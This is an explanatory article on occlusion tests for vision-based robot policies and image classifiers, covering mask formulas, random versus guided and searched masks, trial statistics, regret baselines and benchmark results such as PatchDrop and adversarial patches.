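# Random and guided occlusion as robustness tests for vision-based agents

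## What an occlusion test is

An occlusion test hides part of an agent's visual input and measures whether the agent still acts well. An agent is any system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, such as a game-playing program, a driving model, or a robot arm. Testers also use occlusion to learn which parts of the image the agent depends on.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated robot tasks, uses the instruction "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it" as its worked example. Suppose a tester runs this task twice with the same robot arm, hiding part of the camera image each time. In the first run, software covers a few squares at random positions, which might fall on the table, the wall or the rim of the bowl. In the second, it covers only the bowl, in every frame. The number of hidden pixels might be the same in both runs.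 The first run measures how the arm copes when an arbitrary part of the image is missing, and the second measures how much it depends on seeing the bowl. Either can mislead, since random squares may miss everything that matters, and an arm that has learned where the bowl usually stands may reach it without seeing it.

At every time step the robot receives an observation, here the camera images plus readings from its own joints and gripper. The policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation and the instruction into an action. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an action in LIBERO as a list of seven numbers that drives a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm. The simulator then checks whether the drawer is open and the bowl is inside it, and ends the attempt once both are true.

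The success rate is the share of attempts the agent completes. Liu and colleagues gave each policy 20 attempts of at most 600 steps. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a test suite for visual robustness built on the same tasks, uses ten attempts per task and condition, each from a different starting arrangement. With ten attempts, the rate for a single task changes in steps of ten percentage points, so small differences are meaningful only when averaged over many tasks.

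### The masked image

One formula covers nearly every mask that testers paint onto an image:

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·f

Here x is the original image and x' is the image the policy receives instead. The mask, M, is a grid with the same height and width as the image. It is 1 at every pixel the tester hides and 0 everywhere else. The fill, f, is an image of the same size that contains the replacement pixels. The dot means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula returns the original pixel where M is 0 and the fill pixel where M is 1.

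Mask values between 0 and 1 blend the original frame with the fill. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) uses a soft mask of this kind, a bell-shaped bump centred on one spot, with a blurred copy of the same frame as the fill. Placed over the ball in Pong, it blurs the ball and makes its position uncertain. Some papers reverse the convention. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses 1 for the pixels that stay, so anyone comparing formulas has to check which convention each paper uses.

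Most networks have no input that means "missing", so whatever the tester uses to fill the hidden area becomes part of the scene. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a plain grey square adds colour and edges, and might make an image classifier more confident that it is seeing an elephant. Blur is a gentler fill, but it can also mislead. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that agents sometimes mistook the blurred spot for their target, and therefore uses a fill taken from the average of many ordinary frames. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the general trade-off between removing information effectively and avoiding artifacts that were absent from the training data. Increasing the blur does not remove this trade-off, because a very strong blur produces something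 close to a flat patch of colour.

For robots, *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares three fills. Painting the object in the colour of its background is the harshest, because it removes the object's appearance and most of its outline. Black removes colour and texture but can leave a silhouette. A mosaic of coarse blocks removes fine detail but still shows roughly where the object is and how much space it takes up. The choice of fill matters for the LIBERO bowl because the bowl is black. Black paint inside its exact outline leaves a black, bowl-shaped patch in the right place, so the bowl is arguably not hidden.

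### The tester's other choices

Besides the fill, a tester must choose the mask's position, area, shape, start time and duration, and which cameras it affects. Each choice can change the outcome, but papers do not always report them all.

The occluded area can be measured as a share of the whole image or of one object. *LIBERO-VPro* hides 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the object the robot must handle, but if that object is a small bowl, even 100 per cent may be a small part of the image. The shape of the occlusion also matters, even when the area is the same. A block of a thousand pixels can cover the whole bowl, whereas if the thousand pixels are scattered singly, a network can roughly guess each missing value from the intact pixels around it.

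The timing of an occlusion matters because the arm needs different visual information in each phase of a manipulation task: reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. Some conditions in *LIBERO-VPro* black out whole frames or fill them with noise during one chosen phase. Others hide or reveal the object around the time of the grasp.

The effect of a mask's duration also depends on how often the policy receives a new camera observation. Many robot policies output actions in batches. In *See like a Robot* (2026), for instance, the main policies predict 50 actions from one observation and execute 25 of them before taking the next. A mask that lasts ten steps could start and end between two observations, in which case the policy would never receive a masked image.

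Robots in these tests usually have two cameras, one viewing the scene from outside and one on the wrist. If the bowl is hidden from the first, it may still be fully visible from the second, so Shi and colleagues apply the same kind of mask in every view where the region appears. *LIBERO-VPro* also has conditions that remove one camera's view entirely, and some of these replace it with a constant image or a copy of the other camera's image. The copy is a more unusual input than a black frame because it gives the policy a normal image from the wrong viewpoint.

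### Random and guided occlusion

In random occlusion, the tester draws the hidden parts from a stated probability distribution that ignores their importance. The distribution needs to be stated because random occlusion includes quite different tests, such as placing squares uniformly over the image, dropping single pixels at a fixed rate, and losing whole frames with a fixed probability. Randomness can also apply to time alone. *Recovering the View* (2026), a benchmark for robots that can move their own camera, guides the placement by always blocking the object that matters at the current stage of the task. In one of its two conditions, it draws the later moments of blocking at random, one from each of six time windows per attempt.

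Guided occlusion hides parts because they are important, and testers have three main ways of deciding what is important.

One is an attribution map, which scores how much each image region influences the model's output. Greydanus and colleagues build theirs by blurring one spot, recording how far the output shifts, and repeating this at every fifth pixel across the frame, so the map combines the results of many small occlusion tests. Other methods use gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to small changes in each pixel. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) use gradients to guide tests of a small wheeled robot whose network steers from camera images. They apply Integrated Gradients, which adds up each pixel's influence as the picture fades in from black, to a set of representative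 images. They then sum the absolute scores into a single map and rescale it so that the values add up to 1. They use this map as a probability distribution for placing patches of noise, so the patches land more often on the regions that most affect the steering.

Object labels are the second source of guidance. A simulator can output which pixels belong to the bowl, the cabinet or the arm, and the LIBERO file for the drawer task lists the bowl and the cabinet as its objects of interest. Shi and colleagues use such labels to mask the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background. Labels reflect what a person thinks the task requires, so they may differ from an attribution map, which reflects what influences the model, whether or not it should.

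Labels also make it easy to build a matched control, which is a second mask of the same area, and ideally the same shape and fill, placed where it should not matter. *See like a Robot* gives an example. Its robot receives a colour image and a map giving the position in space of every visible point. The testers blanked the map over the target object and the robot. They then moved the same mask to a random spot irrelevant to the task, and in a third condition blanked an equal number of scattered pixels. All three conditions left the colour image unchanged, so they test only the position data.

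The remaining method is search, in which a program tries many masks and keeps the most harmful. Fong and Vedaldi set up an early version for image classifiers as a "deletion game": find the smallest mask that makes the classifier's score for the target class collapse. In the notation above, the program looks for the M that minimises

λ·|M| + s(x')

where |M| is the hidden area, s(x') is the classifier's score for that class on the masked image, and λ sets the price of hiding more. A high λ yields small masks, a low one lets the mask spread. Left to itself the search is liable to find odd, finely structured masks that trigger quirks of the network without covering the object at all, so Fong and Vedaldi force the masks to be smooth and shift them slightly at random during the search.

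Random and guided occlusion can be combined. Sohail and colleagues run a search that adds, removes, moves or resizes circular patches, and they use an attribution map only to make some patch locations more likely than others. The search compares candidates on two measures, the change in steering and the number of pixels altered. It drops a candidate if another is at least as good on both and better on one.

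### One frame or the whole task

A single-frame test masks one recorded input and measures the change in the model's output. No robot moves. Greydanus and colleagues score the change as

S = ½·‖π(x) − π(x')‖²

where π(x) stands for the list of raw scores the network gives to the possible actions, and the double bars measure the length of the difference between the two lists. Only the current frame carries the mask; earlier frames, which their agents also use, stay as they were. Such tests are cheap enough to repeat for hundreds of positions in one frame.

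A full-task test keeps the agent acting under the mask until it succeeds or fails, so its errors affect what it sees next. Sohail and colleagues point out that the image determines the command, the command moves the robot, and the movement determines the next image, so a large change in output need not cause a failure, while a run of small ones can add up to one. With the bowl hidden, the arm might lurch sideways in one step and recover in the next. Or it might drift a few millimetres to the left at every step, which would hardly change a single-frame score, and close its gripper on air. The success rate would count that as a failure, but each attempt yields only a success or a failure and doesn't show which frame caused the failure.

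### Painted masks and physical obstacles

The tests described so far change only the image, but a tester can also add an object to the scene to block the camera's view. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in simulation in *LIBERO-Occ*, which they illustrate with the bowl-and-drawer instruction. They place an extra household object directly between the main camera and the target, and measure severity as the share of the target's visible area that the object hides. They discard scenes where the obstacle collides with something or hides the target almost completely. They then replay the original human demonstration in each remaining scene and keep the scene only if the demonstration still succeeds, which guards against blaming the policy for failing a task that the obstacle has made impossible.

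In *Recovering the View*, by contrast, the obstacle is a thin box facing the camera that must leave no more than two pixels of the target visible. This is fair because the robot can move its camera to look around the box.

An obstacle looks like an ordinary part of the scene, with natural texture and no artificial edges. It also takes up space, so the arm may hit it, and it may block one camera but not the wrist camera. It stays in place when the target moves, whereas a mask drawn from object labels moves with the target. A painted mask therefore removes one piece of visual information more precisely, but an obstacle is closer to what happens in a kitchen.

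### VLAs, WAMs and the LIBERO tasks

The experiments use two main families of robot policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and a written instruction to actions. Developers usually make one by further training an image-and-text model on robot demonstrations. *LaLa-World* (2026) gives RT-2, OpenVLA and π0.5 as examples. A world-action model (WAM) also models how the scene will change. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, many WAMs are built from video-generating models, so they start with knowledge of motion, while VLAs start with knowledge of words and objects. DreamZero, the model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), takes in images, an instruction and the robot's own state, and predicts the coming video frames and the actions together, so an occluded frame feeds into both predictions. Some WAMs don't generate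 future frames at run time. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) includes designs that use video prediction only as an extra training task.

Most of these policies are tested on LIBERO, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built to study robots that learn one task after another. Robustness testers adopted it later. It has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Three sets of ten vary the layout (LIBERO-Spatial), the objects (LIBERO-Object) or the goal (LIBERO-Goal). The remaining hundred include ten long tasks, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. Robustness tests typically use these ten with the other three sets, for 40 tasks in all.

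In LIBERO-Goal, the objects keep the same spatial arrangement from task to task. In the scene file that Liu and colleagues print for the bowl-and-drawer example, the bowl starts somewhere inside a square about five centimetres across. This matters for occlusion because a policy trained on fifty demonstrations from so small an area could easily learn a spatial prior, an expectation of where things are that can substitute for seeing them.

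## What random and guided tests can prove

Tests with random masks, object-guided masks and searched masks all produce a success rate, but the three rates estimate different quantities, so they are not interchangeable measures of "robustness". Let J(m) be the chance that the agent completes its task under mask m, averaged over everything else that varies between attempts, such as the bowl's starting position. The mask m may be one fixed pattern or a sequence with a pattern for every frame.

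A random test draws masks from a distribution D and counts successes. It estimates average performance:

J_avg = E[J(m)], with m drawn from D

E stands for the average. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define robustness in this way, as the probability that a network violates a stated requirement when its inputs come from a chosen distribution. They argue that a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no answer because most applications tolerate some risk. The drawback is that J_avg changes with the distribution, even when the agent stays the same.

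An object-guided test estimates performance given that a named thing o, such as the bowl, is hidden:

J_obj = E[J(m) | m hides o]

Li and colleagues report such figures when they group their results by whether the obstacle hides the object or the place it should go.

A search looks for the mask that does the most damage. Its target is

J_worst = min J(m), over all m in a permitted set

where the permitted set might be every mask that covers at most a quarter of the image. A real search returns the worst mask it happened to find, and J for that mask is either equal to J_worst or higher. So searches err in the agent's favour.

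J_worst can never exceed the other two, as long as their masks belong to the permitted set. Between J_avg and J_obj there is no fixed order, since an agent with a strong spatial prior may do as well without seeing the bowl as it does under random squares. What links them is the chance q that a random mask hides the object:

J_avg = q·J_obj + (1 − q)·J_vis

J_vis is the average over masks that leave at least part of the object in view. Take an agent that succeeds 95% of the time when it sees any of the object and never when it doesn't. If q is 0.36%, its random-mask score is 94.7%. Total dependence on one object has cost it a third of a percentage point. (The J_obj in this equation comes from random masks that hide the object along with other things. A mask cut to the object's outline hides nothing else, and may give a different figure.)

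Average-case and worst-case results can differ greatly. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinarily trained image classifier with small changes to its input pixels. Random changes left its correct answers unchanged 97.6% of the time, while changes chosen by search reduced its accuracy to zero. These faint changes covered the whole picture, so the numbers do not carry over to masks, but the same two quantities, average and worst case, apply. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analysed a "semi-random" case between the two, in which the search may use only a randomly chosen subset of directions. They found that the results move from the random case to the worst case as that subset grows. The equivalent for masks would be to draw a few dozen at random and keep the most damaging one.

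### The same area, very different tests

Many vision networks cut an image into a grid of patches. Suppose the grid is 14 × 14 (196 patches), the key object fills a 2 × 2 block, and the agent fails only if all four of those patches are hidden.

| Mask | Share of image hidden | Chance that the whole object is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 98 random patches | 50% | 6.1% |
| 49 random patches | 25% | 0.36% |
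| One random 7 × 7 square, object in a corner | 25% | 1.6% |
| One random 7 × 7 square, object in the centre | 25% | 56% |
| The object's own four patches | 2% | 100% |

For scattered patches the arithmetic is a chain of draws without replacement. With 98 hidden, the first object patch is among them with probability 98/196, the second then with probability 97/195, and so on:

98/196 × 97/195 × 96/194 × 95/193 ≈ 0.061

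The random mask covers half the image but still leaves the agent the information it needs about 94% of the time, whereas the guided mask covers only 2% of the image and removes that information every time.

A 7 × 7 square fits into the grid in 8 positions across and 8 down, so it has 64 possible positions. Only one of them covers a 2 × 2 block in the corner, but 36 cover a block in the centre (6 of the 8 in each direction). Both cases mask 49 patches, as does the scattered test, yet the failure rate ranges from 0.36% in the scattered test to 56% for the central block. A paper that reports only "25% of the image masked" omits the mask's shape and the block's location, which largely determine its result.

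The ranking also depends on how the agent fails. The example assumed an agent that could tolerate losing some of the four patches. If losing any one of them makes the agent fail, 49 scattered patches cause a failure 69% of the time. The single square causes a failure 6% of the time when the object is in the corner, and always when it is in the centre, because every 7 × 7 square touches a central object. Scattering is then the harsher test if the object is in the corner, but the milder one if it is in the centre.

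Scattered masks can be harder for real networks. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested classifiers built on CLIP, a type of model trained to match pictures with captions. For one classifier, a summary measure of accuracy over all levels of occlusion was 60 to 62% for simulated rain and snow, and 77 to 81% for sliding blocks, bars and grids. Rain and snow hide parts of the picture and also add new edges all over it. The patch example counts only what is hidden, so it shows how mask geometry works but cannot predict which mask will be hardest for a given network.

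### Masks that change from frame to frame

An agent might tolerate a short blackout but fail if the object disappears for five frames in a row. If the tester again hides 98 patches and keeps one mask for the whole attempt, the object is hidden for all five frames with probability 6.1%, as before. If the tester draws a new mask for every frame, the probability falls to 0.061 to the fifth power, or about 8 in 10 million.

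That figure is for one particular run of five. Such a run could begin at many points in a 600-frame attempt, but only about one attempt in 2,200 would contain one. Both tests hide the object for the same average number of frames, about 36 in 600. The fresh masks spread those frames over every attempt as isolated flickers, while the fixed mask concentrates them in one attempt out of sixteen, hiding the object from start to finish. An agent that carries information over from the previous frame will easily pass the fresh-mask test, but that is little evidence of how it would perform with a cup left in front of the camera.

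The worst case is harder to find over multiple frames because the number of possible mask sequences grows exponentially. A square that stays in place has 64 possible positions, but one that can jump between frames has 64⁵, or more than a billion, possible sequences over just five frames. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) handles this by treating the attacker as a second decision-maker that alters the agent's observation at every step. If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the attacker's best strategy becomes an ordinary sequential decision problem, which can be solved at least when the possible situations are few enough to enumerate. Finding the policy that best withstands such an attacker is harder, because an optimal one does not always exist among policies that react only to the current observation.

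### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose an agent completes 300 attempts under 300 random masks without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If an agent completes n random trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. Drug regulators use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* presents the rule with a warning that observing no cases does not mean there is no risk.

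Robot tests usually have far fewer than 300 trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. After ten, a common number for one task under one condition, it is about 26%. The number of trials needed also rises quickly if some fail. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) calculate that showing with 90% confidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 306 if ten do. Comparing two agents can take even more. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each agent. Giving both agents the same starting positions and masks can reduce that number, because the comparison then depends on the pairs of trials in which only one agent fails.

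The bound assumes independent trials. GS and colleagues draw a new initial state and new noise for every attempt. Three hundred frames from one video would not be independent. Neither would three hundred trials that use ten masks thirty times each, because a dangerous mask that isn't among those ten is never tested.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the masks. For example, the forgiving patch agent fails 0.36% of the time under 49 scattered patches, so it has about a one-in-three chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If it does, the tester would correctly report a failure rate below 1% under scattered patches, even though the agent fails whenever its object is covered.

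GS and colleagues measured how much the choice of distribution can matter, using agents that read joint and sensor values instead of images. One agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot failed 3.1% of the time under bounded noise at level 0.06 and 91% of the time under uniform noise at level 0.05. The levels may not be comparable across the two kinds of noise, so this doesn't establish that uniform noise is harsher. It does mean that a certificate earned under bounded noise gives no useful information about how the agent will perform under uniform noise.

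Where a single failure would be catastrophic, random testing may require too many trials to be practical. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million good miles. The carmaker would have to test the car for at least that distance to be reasonably sure it was worth deploying. They also tested a simulated humanoid that only had to stay standing. With random starting postures, it took a median of 110,000 attempts to find a fall. They then trained a predictor on the falls of earlier, less stable versions of the same agent and used it to choose the postures, which reduced the median to 33.

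A failure rate measured on hand-picked cases is far too high as an estimate of the average, but Uesato and colleagues correct for that by weighting each trial. If p(m) is the probability of a mask under the original distribution and g(m) its probability under the guided one, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ [p(m)/g(m)] · c(m)

where c(m) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. (Their version has starting conditions in place of masks.) Say a tester of the patch agent draws half the masks from the ordinary 49-patch distribution and half from only those that cover the object. About half the trials will fail. Each failure has a weight of roughly 1/141, and the estimate comes back to 0.36%. Guided sampling can therefore serve an average-case question too, on condition that the guided distribution never gives zero probability to a mask that could cause a failure, and that the tester knows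 both probabilities. A hand-drawn mask over the bowl has no known p(m), so its result cannot be converted.

### When a search finds nothing

A test can prove that a harmful mask exists by finding one, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, because a different search or a larger budget might find one. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes true robustness, which means that no harmful change exists, from the failure rate of an attack, which is just a quantity that a tester can compute.

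One classifier in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark shows why surviving a weak search is poor evidence of robustness. Its training put extra weight on the random changes that hurt it most. It kept 41.8% accuracy against a ten-step search, which looks like resistance, but twenty steps of the same search reduced its accuracy to 33.5%, and a different search method reduced it to zero. Guidance also matters when testing robots. In Sohail and colleagues' tests, the search had a median success rate of 70% with the attribution map and 54% without it, so testing without the map would have made the controller look more robust than it was.

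A tester can try every mask in some sets. The 7 × 7 square has 64 positions, so 64 runs cover them all for one image and one fill. But there are about 5 × 10⁴⁶ ways to choose 49 scattered patches, which is too many to test. Even with a single rectangle, testers sometimes skip positions. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) describes its search for the worst position of a grey rectangle as exhaustive, but to save time it moves the rectangle five pixels at a time on faces and two on traffic signs, so it doesn't test the positions in between.

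A solver can sometimes prove that a classifier is robust without trying every mask. In *OccRob*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call a classifier robust on an image if its answer stays the same wherever an occlusion of a given size lands, including positions between pixels. They express the occlusion as extra layers in front of the network and pass the combined network to a solver, which returns either a proof or a counterexample. In one counterexample, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels makes the network classify a 70 km/h sign as 30 km/h. They also show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow. Their experiments used six fully connected networks on single images, and a proof about a large robot policy over hundreds of frames would be much harder.

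Noise can also make an agent look less robust than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time regardless of the mask, and a tester masks each of 64 squares in turn, with ten attempts per square. By chance alone, at least one square will more likely than not score 60% or lower. Reporting that score as the worst case would make the agent look fragile even though the mask had no effect. The tester can check for this with little extra work by rerunning the worst mask on fresh attempts.

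### Cues that back each other up

A robot might be able to find a drawer by either its handle or the outline of the cabinet. If only one of these cues is hidden, the robot uses the other and still succeeds. A tester who masks one cue at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, even though the robot fails when both are hidden.

The patch agent has the same property on a smaller scale. Hiding its patches one at a time takes 196 tests, and none of them causes a failure, so a map built from those tests would give the key object a score of zero. Hiding any of the 19,110 pairs of patches doesn't cause a failure either. Exactly one of the nearly 60 million ways to hide four patches makes the agent fail.

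Robots with several sensors have a good deal of this redundancy. *Physical AI* cites results for OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, on the LIBERO tasks. It succeeded 95.3% of the time when trained with one camera image, and 97.1% when trained with a wrist camera and readings of the robot's own joints as well. The extra inputs added less than two points, so the first camera already provided most of what they offer for these tasks. But the two policies were trained separately. The one trained with all the inputs may rely heavily on the wrist camera, and only masking that camera would reveal this.

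Large random masks have the advantage that they can hide two cues at once without the tester having to identify them, but they rarely do. If an agent can use either of two objects that cover four patches each, masking 98 random patches hides both completely 0.34% of the time. A tester who suspects a particular pair does better to mask each object alone and then both together. Published object-masking experiments are likely to omit the joint test, and without it, "the robot does not need to see the handle" is too strong a conclusion.

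### What the best possible agent would score

Some masks remove information that nothing else in the agent's input can replace. This creates partial observability, where situations that require different actions look the same to the agent. Suppose the bowl is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mask hides it completely, no other cue reveals its position, and the arm gets one try. No policy can succeed more than 50% of the time, so an agent that scores 50% has made no avoidable mistake, and its failures don't show a flaw in its vision.

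So a score under occlusion needs a reference. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, build this into their definition: a robust model is one that does not degrade much faster than it has to, compared for instance with an optimal model. The shortfall is known as regret:

regret(m) = J*(m) − J(m)

where J*(m) is the best achievable score. The difficulty is in deciding what "best achievable" allows. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, compare the agent with the best policy for each situation taken separately, which amounts to a policy that knows where the bowl is. Their example is a pair of T-shaped mazes with the goal in opposite arms. Going the right way earns 1 and the wrong way −1, and the agent cannot tell the mazes apart. It can do no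 better than an average of 0, so it carries a regret of 1 that no amount of training will remove.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits expected regret into a part that a better policy could recover and an irreducible part. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time when the bowl is hidden, and a policy that knew the bowl's position would always succeed. The regret is then 60 percentage points, of which 50 are irreducible and a better policy could recover the other 10.

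The distinction matters most for searches. A search that only minimises success can do so by covering everything the task depends on, and Beukman and colleagues note that pure worst-case methods tend to pick impossible cases. Searching for high regret avoids cases where even the informed policy fails, but it can still get stuck on cases like the T-mazes, where the regret is large and no policy could reduce it. To find the agent's own weaknesses, the search has to compare the agent with a policy that gets the same masked images.

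Nobody knows J* exactly for a realistic task, so testers use stand-ins. Image-recognition researchers often use human accuracy. For robots, if another policy does better than the tested one under the same mask, J* must be at least as high as that policy's score. A policy trained on masked images is an obvious one to try. Li and colleagues check their scenes by replaying human demonstrations, but these replays don't establish a lower bound on J*. The person who recorded them had an unobstructed view, so a successful replay doesn't show that the blocked camera's images contain enough information to choose the movement.

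The reference must also have the same sensors and freedom to act as the agent. *Physical AI* points out that no estimation method can recover unobservable information, but moving a camera may end the occlusion, and touch can detect contacts that vision misses. If the arm is allowed to reach left, feel nothing and then try the right, the ceiling for the hidden bowl is no longer 50%.

A high score also needs a reference, here at the bottom of the scale, because part of the score may come from a spatial prior alone. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time with the bowl masked, the natural comparison is the same agent given a blank image throughout. If it still succeeds about 70% of the time, the rest of the image contributed almost nothing either.

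## Occlusion tests on image classifiers

An image classifier takes one picture and returns one label. Testing it on a masked picture takes a single pass through the network, so a tester can apply the same masks to tens of thousands of pictures and to many networks. The classifier's output doesn't affect its next input, which makes classifiers the most controlled setting for comparing random and guided occlusion. The best-known experiments date from 2021 and 2022. Their scores are out of date, but they exposed problems that also affect tests of agents.

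Most occlusion tests on image classifiers compare convolutional networks with vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and builds up its answer from local detail. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them, with weights computed from the patches' content.

### Dropping patches

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) introduced a test called PatchDrop in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. They divided each of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. They then blacked out some patches and checked whether a network still gave the right label.

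Naseer and colleagues chose which patches to remove in three ways. Random PatchDrop removes a given number at random, and its scores are averages over five runs. Salient PatchDrop targets the foreground, which they located with DINO, a separate vision transformer trained without labels. In DINO's last attention layer, the patches that contribute most to its summary of the image tend to lie on the main object. Salient PatchDrop removes the patches that account for the top Q per cent of that contribution, and non-salient PatchDrop removes those that account for the lowest Q per cent. The salient and non-salient versions therefore select patches by their importance in DINO, which may differ from their importance in the network being tested.

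With half of each image's patches dropped at random, DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, still labelled 70% of the images correctly. ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about the same size, scored 0.1%. With 80% of each image hidden, the best DeiT model scored about 60% and ResNet-50 scored zero. With 90% hidden, DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S, scored 37%.

The transformers also beat ResNet-50 under both guided masks. For DeiT-B, Naseer and colleagues report 81.7% accuracy on intact images, 75.5% with a random half of the image dropped, and 68.1% and 71.3% under the two guided masks. (Their caption contradicts itself over which of the last two figures is for the foreground mask.) Both guided masks lowered accuracy more than the random one, but the masks hid different amounts of the image. Half of the foreground information may sit in a tenth of the pixels, while half of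 the background information may take up most of the picture. Without a control matched for area, readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from the importance of what was hidden and how much from its area.

The 60% figure also depends on the shape of the mask, because some of the 39 scattered patches left visible will usually show part of the object. When Naseer and colleagues dropped larger blocks from a 4 × 4 grid, the gap between the transformers and ResNet-50 narrowed considerably.

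Missing information may explain less of ResNet-50's collapse than it seems to. In another experiment, Naseer and colleagues shrank each picture to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 × 224 frame. About two thirds of the input was black, but the whole object was still visible. DeiT-S labelled 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. Shrinking the object probably caused some of ResNet-50's errors, but a large black area seems to disrupt the model even when it covers none of the picture.

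Not all convolutional networks share this weakness. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) repeated the random test with newer models. ResNet-50's score fell from 97% to 1% as the masked share grew. At the heaviest level, ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional design, still scored 58%, close to the 61% of ViT-T, a small transformer.

### Corrupted and adversarial patches

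Differences in training can also be mistaken for differences in architecture. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2022) therefore paired transformers with convolutional networks of similar size and trained both with the same recipe. It tested each pair on images that both networks classified correctly when intact.

The random test applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen patches, each about 0.5% of the image. The adversarial test replaced a patch with noise and adjusted the noise over 10,000 steps to lower the network's probability for the correct label. This attack therefore keeps the mask fixed and searches over the fill.

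The table gives the share of images that each network then got wrong.

| Network | 32 corrupted patches | 96 corrupted patches | All 196 corrupted | 1 adversarial patch | 2 adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% |
| DeiT-small | 1.8% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8% | 31.6% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4% | 14.6% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% |

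With 96 randomly placed corrupted patches, ResNet-50 makes about two and a half times as many errors as DeiT-small, but with one adversarial patch, DeiT-small makes twice as many as ResNet-50.

Gu and colleagues trace both results to self-attention. The transformer gives little weight to a patch of ordinary corruption, which limits the damage, but an optimised patch can attract a large share of the weight and affect the whole network. Two checks support this explanation. Flattening the attention weights, so that no single patch could dominate, made the transformers harder to fool. A network that uses the same patches without self-attention was about as resistant as ResNet-50.

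A random test alone therefore cannot rank models for every purpose. A tester who saw only the results for corrupted patches would choose DeiT-small, which might be the right choice for dirt on a lens but the wrong one if someone can stick a printed pattern in view of the camera.

This reversal may not extend to ordinary occlusion, because the attack could give the patch any pixel values, and a cup in front of the camera is very unlikely to have such a pattern. The experiment also doesn't show which network would be more accurate with a plain mask in the worst possible place. Nor is the reversal true of every transformer, since Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, resisted the adversarial patches as well as the convolutional networks did.

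The result also depends on the type of attack. Naseer and colleagues found transformers *more* robust than ResNet-50 to a patch optimised to work on all images, whereas Gu and colleagues optimised theirs for each image. *Patch-Fool* (2022), which describes another attack on single patches, reports that the ranking seems to depend on how many pixels the attacker changes and how strongly.

### People and models on the same images

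Kassaw and colleagues based their comparison on 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object, cropped from videos with real occlusions. They sorted the images into three levels: no occlusion, up to half of the object hidden, and more than half hidden. They fine-tuned every model on unoccluded images only. They used human accuracy as a stand-in for the best achievable score. Twenty people each labelled 200 images from a subset of 552 that excluded blurred and very small images, and the analysis left out the two worst-performing participants.

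People scored 94.7%, 86.2% and 80.0% at the three levels. The best model, a Swin transformer whose training included blends of two images, scored 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2%. The human lead under occlusion is less than three points. Each level has only 184 images, so this lead is about five images and could easily be chance.

The gap between models and people was wider behind finely divided occluders, such as grids and slanting lines, than behind solid boxes, by about nine points at the heaviest occlusion. Relative to people, Swin also did worse with squares of four pixels or less than with squares of eight or more. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that occluders smaller than the network's patches contaminate every patch, while larger ones leave some patches clean. These tests were small, with five people labelling 50 images each.

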